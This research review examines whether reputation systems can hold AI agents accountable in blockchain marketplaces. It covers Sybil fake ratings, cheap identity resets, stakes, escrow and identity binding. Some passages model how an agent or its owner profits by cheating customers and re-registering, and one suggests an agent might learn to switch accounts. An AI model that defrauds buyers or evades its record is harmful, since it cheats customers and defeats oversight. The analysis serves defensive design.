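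In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working Validation Registry on the three blockchains they studied, so buyers could rely only on the other two registries.

Registration proves that someone controls an address, but it does not name the principal, the person or company that can be held accountable for the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) similarly distinguishes "protocol identity" from "economic identity" and notes that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity on the blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should also link its operator, its software version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behavior.

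An ERC-8004 identity is only loosely tied to the agent that earned its feedback. The owner can transfer the identity token to someone else along with its feedback, or keep the token and replace the software that does the work. The record may then describe an agent that no longer exists, just as the ratings on a secondhand Amazon account describe its previous owner.

One principal can also own many identities. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on January 29. About ten weeks later, 394 addresses owned all of them, and the largest owner held 779. In roughly the first two weeks, 1,816 agents moved to another address at least once, though the old and new addresses may have belonged to the same person.

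By May 13, 2026, owners had registered about 173,000 agents on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports a total of more than 550,000 across blockchain-based AI markets by October. Most registrations are placeholders. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3 percent of agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file listing at least one service.

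The number of owners is just as hard to establish. About 49,000 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share a single description. They could belong to thousands of people who used the same tool or to one operator with thousands of addresses, so ownership on that chain may be less widely spread than it looks.

### Who writes the feedback

The Reputation Registry rejects ratings from an agent's own owner or operators, but an owner can still post one from another address. Reviewers do not have to show that they bought anything. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to May 13, including about 155,000 ratings, and looked for reviewer addresses that the same person might control.

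A new address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address back to whoever first sent it currency, and then to whoever had funded that sender. If several reviewers led back to the same source, the researchers flagged those reviewers as likely Sybil identities, meaning identities that one principal runs while they appear independent. They ignored funding from programs on the blockchain, since those can serve many unrelated people.

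| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents that keep any ratings without them | 84.5% | 27.7% | 10.6% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three blockchains, about one in six rated agents has any ratings left after the flagged ones are removed. Zhang and colleagues quote another calculation from the study, which gives slightly different shares of 84.2, 22.1 and 13.2 percent.

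Reviewers' behavior is better evidence that they are the same person than a shared source of funds. Strangers who withdrew their first currency from the same exchange could look connected, and a careful manipulator could avoid detection by funding each address separately. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 addresses with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there, and 73 percent of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those addresses then did nothing more.

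Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent any agent the kind of payment x402 uses. Some of the others may have had honest reasons to post, since labels such as "reachable" suggest automatic checks of whether an agent responds, which don't require a purchase. But buyers cannot treat these ratings as reports from past customers.

Not all the flagged ratings were favorable. On Ethereum, removing them lowered the typical score by 7 points among agents that still had other ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the typical score by about 10 points. The result for Base is unclear because one of the study's two calculations put the typical rise at 9 points and the other at almost nothing. Manipulators on Ethereum seem to have chosen their targets. In the study's second calculation, 81 percent of the agents offering a service had flagged ratings,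 and removing those ratings lowered their typical score by about 16 points.

A single rating can greatly lower an agent's average because the standard does not set a scale. Reviewers have posted satisfaction scores, response times and revenue in dollars in the same field, and a built-in function averages whichever ratings the buyer selects. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

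Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would only partly prevent manipulation, because most agents have few ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten ratings of 100 to reach 90, but for the typical agent, a single rating of 100 was enough to pass 90. Submitting that rating would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the typical agent with traceable income had received $0.70. Using the median instead of the average would make one extreme rating much less damaging, but a manipulator could still submit more ratings than the honest reviewers.

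Xiong and colleagues do not report what a new identity costs. Ramji and colleagues assume $0.017 per transaction or new account, the average fee on the blockchains that x402 uses. Registering an agent records more data than a simple payment does, so it may cost more on Ethereum. But owners can spread part of the fee by registering many agents in one transaction, up to 182 in Liu's data. Either way, a new identity costs far less than the few hundred dollars that brokers charged for a new Amazon account.

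### Ratings based on payments

Posting a fake rating costs little because it doesn't require a purchase, so Ramji and colleagues propose using payments themselves as ratings. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, so they have an interest in this kind of commerce.

Their system, Anduin, gives each buyer a separate ranking of sellers. It starts with the sellers the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spent money. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. A second customer has paid $8 each to the translation service and a search service, and a third has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues treat these payments as pipes of different widths and ask how much could flow from the buyer to the search service.

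They tested three versions. The strictest gives the search service a rating of $4, because the buyer's own $4 payment limits it. The second lets each fellow customer draw on the full $4 separately, which gives $4 plus $1, or $5. The third pools the two $4 allowances, so the larger customer can use nearly all of the combined $8, and the rating is $8.

An attacker can create many fake customers and have them pay the attacker's own service, which costs only transaction fees because the money comes back. But a fake customer counts only if it has also paid one of the buyer's known sellers, and the attacker does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed the total paid to those sellers, however many fake customers there are.

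They tested the rankings on 813 buyers who later paid a seller for the first time, checking how often that seller had been at the top of the buyer's list. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to reach the top for all 813 buyers, or to get into their top ten:

| Ranking method | Next new seller ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
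| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, strictest version | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, pooled version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The pooled version predicts purchases about as well as counting fellow customers, and taking first place costs 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. The defense is weaker for a buyer who considers several sellers, because a top-ten place costs under 3 percent of the buyers' spending. It is also weaker for any one buyer. First place with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291, so the attack would be profitable if the attacker could then cheat that buyer out of more than $291.

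The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already knows, and that the attacker's service has no honest customers. A patient cheat could break both assumptions. It could first sell the buyer a genuine service, then have its fake customers pay that service and get the money back. It could also gain honest customers by serving people well for months before cheating them.

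Payments also don't show whether buyers were satisfied. A buyer who pays and receives nothing raises the seller's rating as much as a happy customer who pays the same amount. Unhappy customers may not return, but about half of the buyer-seller pairs had only one payment, so the lack of a second payment is weak evidence of dissatisfaction. Ramji and colleagues measured accuracy by whether the ranking predicted the next purchase, so their test doesn't show whether the highly ranked sellers did good work.

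Anduin has no negative ratings, so an agent has no bad record to escape, and a new identity starts with no reputation. The students in Yamagishi and Matsuda's experiment changed names much less often when buyers could give only praise, probably for the same reason. But an agent that cheats each customer once may not need a new identity, because its old one keeps its rating until the payments behind it are too old to count.

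Honest newcomers do badly under this system. A new seller has no rating until it is paid by someone who has bought from the same seller as another buyer, and a buyer without past purchases gets no rankings. The test covered 813 buyers, under 1 percent of those in the data, because few of the others bought again. Agents that share an address also share a history, which makes the rankings less reliable. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved sellers, but someone would then have to decide who belongs on it.

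### Limiting what a buyer can lose

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach. Their protocol, AgentValve, limits how much buyers can lose to dishonest sellers, whatever names those sellers use.

Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to some other agents. A payment can go through only if there is enough unused trust along one or more chains of agents from buyer to seller. The protocol sets that trust aside during the job, then releases it if the buyer is satisfied or neutral, or permanently removes it if the buyer complains.

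Suppose honest agents trust a group of dishonest ones through only two links, each worth $10. The honest agents can then have at most $20 at risk in that group at any time. The dishonest agents can add thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest buyer must still pass through those two links. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the amount buyers had at risk stayed within the limit.

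A complaint uses up the trust that other agents extended to a seller, so a seller who returns under a new identity has to earn more trust or pay for it. New sellers can pay a fee to receive some initial trust from one of a few founding agents, which resembles the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered. A seller can also gain trust through good service and then cheat, but the trust available for payments limits how much it can take before buyers complain.

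Dishonest buyers could use complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues make buyers earn their influence by paying honest sellers and leaving positive feedback. They also cap the length of the chains. If a chain can have at most four links, for example, each dollar of influence that an attacker uses can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

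Approving a common payment with AgentValve costs about $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. That might be reasonable for a $50 job, where the buyer has more to lose. The protocol also relies on the founding agents being honest, and whoever chooses them has some of the power of a marketplace operator. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial payments, so the tests do not show how much trust real agents would place in one another.

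### Faked praise and abandoned records

When identities are easy to create, an agent's owner can use several reviewer accounts at once to pose as satisfied customers, or drop an agent with bad ratings and start a new one under another seller account, repeating this as complaints build up. Both tricks work because nobody can tell that the accounts belong to the same owner.

Fake praise and identity changes can therefore need separate remedies. If every reviewer had to prove a real purchase, fake praise would become more expensive, but a seller with genuine complaints could still register again. If every seller had to prove who they were, complaints would follow them, but they could still post praise from anonymous addresses. Xiong and colleagues recommend giving ratings weight only when something costly or verifiable backs them, such as a payment, a stake or a checked identity. They also suggest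 limiting the total influence of reviewers with the same funder. These measures apply to reviewers, so they do not stop a seller from changing identity.

Cheap fake ratings also make restarting easier. On Base, an owner could give a new agent ten perfect ratings for about three cents, which would hide its lack of a record from any buyer who looked only at the score. Honest owners may also have a reason to restart, because a competitor can ruin an agent's average with a single rating, without buying anything. If the registries made identities permanent before making ratings reliable, these owners would be stuck with false records.

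Owners may not need to hide a restart. An agent with poor ratings on Base could register on BNB Smart Chain, and a buyer who checked only the second blockchain would not see those ratings. Only 629 of the registered agents declared that they were on more than one blockchain, and their scores on one had no reliable relationship with their scores on another.

It is unknown whether owners drop AI agents after bad ratings and replace them, and a limited literature search found no measurements of this. Xiong and colleagues counted registrations and traced reviewers, but did not follow sellers from one identity to the next. Their method could be a starting point, since a new agent's address also needs currency for fees, and a careless owner might fund it from the same source as the old one. But researchers would first have to find agents with real customers and genuine complaints, and most registered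 agents offer no service.

The search did not cover experiments in which language models sell services, receive ratings and can take new identities, so some may exist. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, the simulation described earlier, includes a question about identity resets, but the answers are only stated intentions. A closer equivalent of Wibral's experiment would let language-model sellers reset their identities while they trade, without suggesting a reason to do so, and compare them with sellers who have to keep their ratings.

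## Would the measured penalties deter an AI agent that can change its identity?

The eBay figures come from human sellers, but they allow a rough estimate of whether an owner would gain by dropping an AI agent after bad ratings. No one seems to have measured how much less buyers pay an agent with no record.

### How many unfilled orders pay for a restart

Suppose a seller with a good record takes payment for several orders, delivers nothing and opens a new account. Suppose also that buyers pay the new account 8.1 percent less, as in the postcard experiment, until they recognize the seller's quality. Hui and colleagues' two estimates of how long that takes were 25 and 100 sales. Over 25 sales, the seller would lose about 2 times the usual sale price, which three unfilled orders would cover. Over 100 sales, the loss would be about 8 times the usual price, which nine unfilled orders would cover.

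Buyers paid the established account 8.1 percent more, so the discount from its price is closer to 7.5 percent, and two or eight orders would be enough. The experiment's margin of error matters more than this correction. If the difference were about 19 percent, the top of the confidence interval, restarting would cost the price of about 5 or 19 sales.

The calculation assumes that every order has the same price, that no cheated buyer gets a refund, and that the new account sells as much as the old one. It also assumes that the discount stays at 8.1 percent while buyers are learning about the seller and then disappears. Finally, it counts the whole price of an unfilled order as gain and treats the new account as free. The table changes these assumptions one at a time:

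| Change to the calculation | Orders needed, N = 25 | Orders needed, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
| Half the cheated buyers recover their money | 5 | 17 |
| The discount shrinks steadily to zero | 2 | 5 |
| The seller could have filled the orders, at two-thirds of the price | 4 | 13 |
| The new account sells half as much | 6 | 21 |
| Sales cost one cent and registration costs $0.017 | 4 | 10 |
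| Sales cost $50 and a ready-made verified account costs $300 | 9 | 15 |

The row on lost sales uses the costs of the earlier postcard dealer, who spends $10 on each $15 lot, and covers the time the old account would have taken to make N sales. The loss would be larger if slow sales also made buyers take longer to learn about the seller. If escrow held every payment until delivery, the seller could not recover the cost of a restart by leaving orders unfilled, no matter how many.

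The fourth row matters for agents because many of their services cost almost nothing to perform, so an owner gains little by skipping a one-cent lookup that the agent could have done. The owner gains instead by taking orders that the agent could not have filled, or by keeping money that customers hand over for another purpose, such as trading.

Equal prices may be the least realistic assumption. An owner could build a record on one-cent lookups and then take payment for a single $50 job without doing it. That payment would be about 600 times what the discount costs over 100 one-cent sales. Human sellers can do the same with cheap and expensive goods, but an agent can make the cheap sales with almost no labor. Buyers would therefore need to know the value of the sales behind a rating as well as their number.

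None of these changes raises the cost of a restart above 21 sale prices. Based on the eBay figures, the newcomer discount would deter an owner who could collect only a few prepaid orders before the first complaint appeared, but not one who could collect a few dozen.

### A model of agents that can start again

The calculation treats cheating as a single event. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models an agent that can cheat and start again in any period. Its reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1: the level, which is how well customers have rated the agent, and the maturity, which is how much evidence supports that rating. An agent with three perfect ratings has the same level as one with 3,000, but much lower maturity. The amount of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period, *v*, rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero.

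An agent that books travel might receive $500 from customers for tickets and earn a $50 commission, so its fee, *f*, is 0.1 of the business it handles. If it could keep the whole $500 without booking anything, the share it can take, *θ*, would be 1. After cheating, it pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a low level and a low maturity.

A marketplace can also require the agent to deposit a stake, *κ*, a share of the business that it would lose by cheating. Each dollar on deposit costs the owner *a* per period, because the owner could have used the money elsewhere. The last term, *β*, is the weight the owner gives to income one period later. If *β* is 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents now, and a permanent income of one dollar per period is worth $20, compared with only $5 if *β* is 0.8. Gatta and colleagues note that *β* is closer to 1 when customers arrive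 more often.

They obtain an exact result for the limit in which reputation changes so slowly that the model can treat it as fixed. An honest agent earns *f* − *aκ* on each dollar of business in every period, which is worth (*f* − *aκ*)/(1 − *β*) in total. A cheating agent takes *θ* − *κ* on each dollar once. It then earns whatever a new identity brings in, and that amount does not depend on how much business the old identity had. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation when

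(*θ* − *κ*)(1 − *β*) − *f* + *aκ* > 0.

The table applies this to the travel agent, with *θ* = 1 and *f* = 0.1. In the last column, each dollar on deposit costs 5 cents per period (*a* = 0.05).

| | *β* = 0.95, no stake | *β* = 0.8, no stake | *β* = 0.8, stake of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest, per dollar of business | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Gain from cheating once, per dollar of business | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
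| Left side of the inequality | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

If the owner is patient, a better reputation makes the agent more trustworthy, because the future commissions are worth twice what the agent could steal. If the owner is impatient and there is no deposit, the agent becomes more dangerous as its reputation improves. With a deposit of 80 cents per dollar of business, it becomes less dangerous instead. At *β* = 0.8, any deposit above two-thirds of the business would be enough.

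The sign of the expression shows how temptation changes with reputation, but whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of re-entry and how much business a new identity attracts. In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues set the re-entry cost at 5 percent of the largest possible business per period and let a new identity attract 1 percent of that business. With these values and an impatient owner, cheating is profitable for every travel agent with more than about 9 percent of the largest possible business. It is profitable for none of them if the owner is patient or the marketplace requires the stake.

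If re-entry were free, cheating would be profitable even for a patient owner as long as the agent had less than about 19 percent of the largest possible business. This result depends partly on the limiting case, in which an agent's reputation never changes. A new agent then has little reason to work honestly, because doing so cannot build its reputation. The limiting case therefore fits an agent with a long record better than a new one.

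Gatta and colleagues tested the limiting formula by solving the full model on a computer. The formula was accurate when each period's feedback counted for a thousandth of the score, and less accurate as that share rose to a tenth and then a fifth. On the registries that AI agents use now, a single rating can change an agent's average greatly, which is far from the limiting case.

A stake has drawbacks. If *a* is greater than 1 − *β*, a larger stake raises the left side of the inequality. With a patient owner and *a* at 0.075, for example, a stake of 0.8 raises it from −0.05 to −0.03. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case and within the ranges they allow, a larger stake never makes an honest agent cheat. But they find that honest agents put in less effort as the stake rises, because the deposit makes extra business less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents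 cheating.

### Keeping the name or dropping it

Gatta and colleagues compare cheating agents that keep their names and receive bad feedback with those that must start again under new names. In their simulations, a forced restart generally made cheating worthwhile for fewer agents, because it destroyed more of an agent's record.

Each version of the model fixes what happens after the fraud, but a real owner could choose whichever consequence lost less business. For example, an agent might have a level and maturity of 0.9 in a market where the latest feedback counts for a tenth of the score. After one fraud with the worst possible feedback, its level drops to 0.81 and its maturity stays about the same. In the simulations, business is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so the agent loses about 5 percent of its business. It would lose almost 99 percent by taking a new identity,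 so the owner would keep the old name and could cheat again.

The version with a forced restart therefore overstates how much a well-established agent has to lose. But for an agent with a short record, a new name may be worth more than a name with one bad rating. Friedman and Resnick's inequality also leaves out the option of keeping the old account after the fraud, because it compares the old account before the fraud only with a new one.

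A permanent name would deter cheating more than either losing a whole record or a small fall in the score, if buyers could see the fraud and refused to deal with the owner again. The simulations compare only those two penalties, so they don't show that marketplaces should make dishonest agents change their names.

### How agents differ from human sellers

A postcard dealer with several accounts still has only one stock of cards and a limited number of hours, but an agent's owner can run many copies of the same software under different names. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, gives an example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88.

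An owner with several identities can build a record for each at the same time. The owner still has to sell at the newcomer discount under each identity, but does so before any fraud and loses no trade while waiting for a new account to become established. A customer who leaves one agent after a bad experience may also move to another with the same owner. In that case the owner loses less than the old account's future sales, so *V(old)* overstates the penalty.

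The owner, or whoever else receives the agent's income, also bears the loss from bad ratings, since the software has no savings to protect. Ratings can therefore give the principal a reason to choose a better model, test it and monitor it, just as they influence a company that employs human staff. But an agent may fail its customers without anyone deciding to cheat. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers and lose track of long tasks. The inequality for cheating and restarting doesn't apply to such failures, because there is no gain to weigh against the penalty. Ratings can still help by directing buyers to more reliable agents.

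*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding principals responsible will not be enough. Some principals will be abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful principal cannot foresee or check every decision an agent makes, because close supervision would cost more than the agent saves. The paper compares holding only principals responsible to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's crimes but not the employee. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. A penalty can influence an agent's own choices only if the agent has a thick identity.

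The argument depends on AI systems having goals that a penalty can obstruct. Arbel and colleagues say that this requires only behavior that responds to consequences, not consciousness. Whether a language model would respond to a falling rating probably depends on its training and instructions. An agent told to protect its account's income might become more honest, or it might learn to change accounts.

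Two agents that use the same model will probably fail at the same tasks, whereas the faults of two careless human dealers are mostly unrelated. An owner who changes an agent's name but keeps its model therefore brings the old faults to the new identity. Ratings of other agents that use the model could warn buyers, but the registries attach each rating to a single agent. Reid and colleagues point out that organizations cannot check which models unknown agents rely on. A buyer who switches sellers after a bad result may unknowingly hire the same model again.

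Ratings help least when buyers cannot judge the work. A buyer knows when a postcard has not arrived but may never discover that a market analysis was wrong. According to Reid and colleagues, software is easy to check because programs pass or fail tests, while legal work requires a qualified person to assess it. If only one in ten cheated buyers noticed, an agent could cheat 10 percent of its customers and receive bad ratings from only 1 percent. The share of complaints could be lower still, since many eBay buyers said nothing about purchases they knew were bad.

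Buyers' own agents may weaken the penalties. Reid and colleagues report that when language models pass on and combine opinions about others, they give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. A seller whose faults go unreported, as happens on eBay, has no reason to return under a new account.

### Making a lost record expensive

Ratings could still deter agents if a good record took longer to earn. If buyers paid 8.1 percent less for each of an agent's first 1,000 sales, restarting would cost the agent the price of 81 sales. Honest newcomers would face the same discount, and many would never complete 1,000 sales. The typical agent with traceable income on Base had received $0.70, which is about 70 sales at one cent each.

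Limiting how much a seller can take costs newcomers less than a long discount. Zhang and colleagues point out that a buyer's program that relies only on a score may risk any amount of money, because the score doesn't limit the payment. With N at 25, an established agent that could hold no more than two prepaid orders at a time would gain slightly less from leaving with the money than the restart would cost. The limit would have to cover the total value of the orders as well as their number, or the owner could wait and commit the fraud on one expensive job.

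No such limit can protect an agent's first customers, because a new agent has no record to lose. It could take two payments, disappear and register again for a few cents. New agents would have to deliver before they were paid, as newcomers did in the online card trades that Friedman and Resnick described. An honest newcomer then risks not being paid. This risk is small for one-cent lookups, which an agent could use to build up a record, but it is more serious for an agent that spends several dollars on computing for each job.

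For larger jobs, escrow can protect both sides. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026. The client pays into escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the client. This removes most of the gain from delivering nothing, but the difficulty of judging the work passes from the client to the evaluator. An evaluator who can't tell a good analysis from a bad one will release the payment for both, and an owner with many identities might control the evaluator as well.

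Stakes also depend on someone's judgment, and like entry fees they are hardest on people with little money. With a stake of 0.8 of the job's price, an agent would need to deposit $40 to accept a $50 job, and $4,000 to work on a hundred such jobs at once. A company could raise that money more easily than a student with a good program. Marketplaces could reduce the deposit as an agent's record grew, but it would then be highest for newcomers, who could least afford it.

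A stake, unlike a rating, works from the first sale. The owner of a new agent with $40 on deposit has $40 to lose, regardless of the agent's name or how many other agents the owner runs. A marketplace that accepted either a deposit or payment after delivery would let newcomers choose the cheaper one.

### Tying agents to their principals

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a license plate to a driver. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to people with authority to see it, for example in a lawsuit, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

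Binding each agent to its principal would not by itself stop whitewashing, because a principal could register a hundred agents, each with its own ratings, and drop any that did badly. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a system in which others can see which agents belong to the same principal, and each person receives at most one root credential. The rating system could then combine the ratings of a principal's agents, or ignore praise they gave one another. This would come close to Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, because all of a person's agents would share one verified record.

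*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each running instance of a system, roughly one chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In a hypothetical example, a user's agent sets up several others, through different companies, to make scam phone calls. Investigators could follow the links from one call back to the original agent and its user.

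Incident records in this scheme could cover a single instance, all of one user's instances, or every copy of a system. With a record for every copy, buyers could learn about a fault that many copies share, and an owner could not hide it by renaming one of them. But a bad score for the whole system would also count against careful owners who used the same model and checked its work, so buyers would need to see each owner's record as well.

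Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge several ways around such an ID. A user could break the link between an old instance and a new one by copying the old one's inputs into the new one. People who run models on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. Users can also lend IDs to one another, although a lender risks damage to the ID's reputation. The owner of a banned agent might pay someone else to use a clean identity, as suspended Amazon sellers can, and restarting would then cost whatever that person charged.

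Neither kind of ID prevents an owner from running different software under an ID with a good record. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype meant to stop this. It confirms the operator's identity with a biometric check and treats the program's code as part of the agent's identity. Cryptographic proofs show which program ran and with what settings, so a replacement would not match the agent's identity. They don't show whether the program did the work well.

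Arbel and colleagues go further and propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate tracing it to the company. Its property would resemble a stake, since a court could take it after a fraud. They expect the AI systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because a bad choice could waste the company's resources. They also expect badly organized A-corps to run out of money.

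That prediction is theoretical, and an A-corp with little property would have little to lose. Its owners could also move the assets out of one company and start another. To prevent whitewashing, a public registry would have to show buyers which companies the same owners had run before. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the system voluntarily, and they discuss how laws could require it.

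Governments have begun to plan for agent identities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents treats identity as a basic way to track what each agent does and who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform for looking up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates, and a Chinese standards committee is drafting an identity code for agents. These measures concern accountability and safety, and buyers' ratings would still need to be linked to the identities.

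Binding still has little legal or technical support. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents and that no technical standard covers every stage of delegating a task to one. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity framework yet verifies an agent or ties its conduct to the authority its principal gave it. It proposes a registration system that is being tested in simulations but has no quantitative results yet. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

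Reid and colleagues see the lack of a widely trusted body that issues digital credentials to agents as the main obstacle, since the technical standards are mature. They compare this with the early web, where the free service Let's Encrypt helped make secure connections nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically. An automatic service could confirm that an agent controls a web address, but confirming that a person has only one credential is harder. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider. Current systems mostly let credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

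Binding could also keep honest newcomers out. If a verified identity cost $300, as much as brokers charged for an Amazon account, an owner would have to sell 30,000 one-cent lookups to recover it. A company with a hundred agents could spread one identity check over all of them at $3 each, while a person with a single agent would pay the full $300. Users would also lose privacy. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that the record of an instance's activities could reveal who its user is, and that a thief or a government could obtain the database linking instances to users. For these reasons, they recommend requiring IDs mainly where agents can do serious damage, such as in large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs keep some access to services.

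A size threshold like the one in the INFORM Consumers Act would let agents avoid checks even more easily than human sellers can. The Act covers only consumer goods, but if a similar law for agents began at the same $5,000 a year, an agent that charged one cent per sale would need 500,000 sales to reach it. An owner could abandon many identities long before that point unless the marketplace combined the sales of all the owner's agents, which would require knowing who the owner was.
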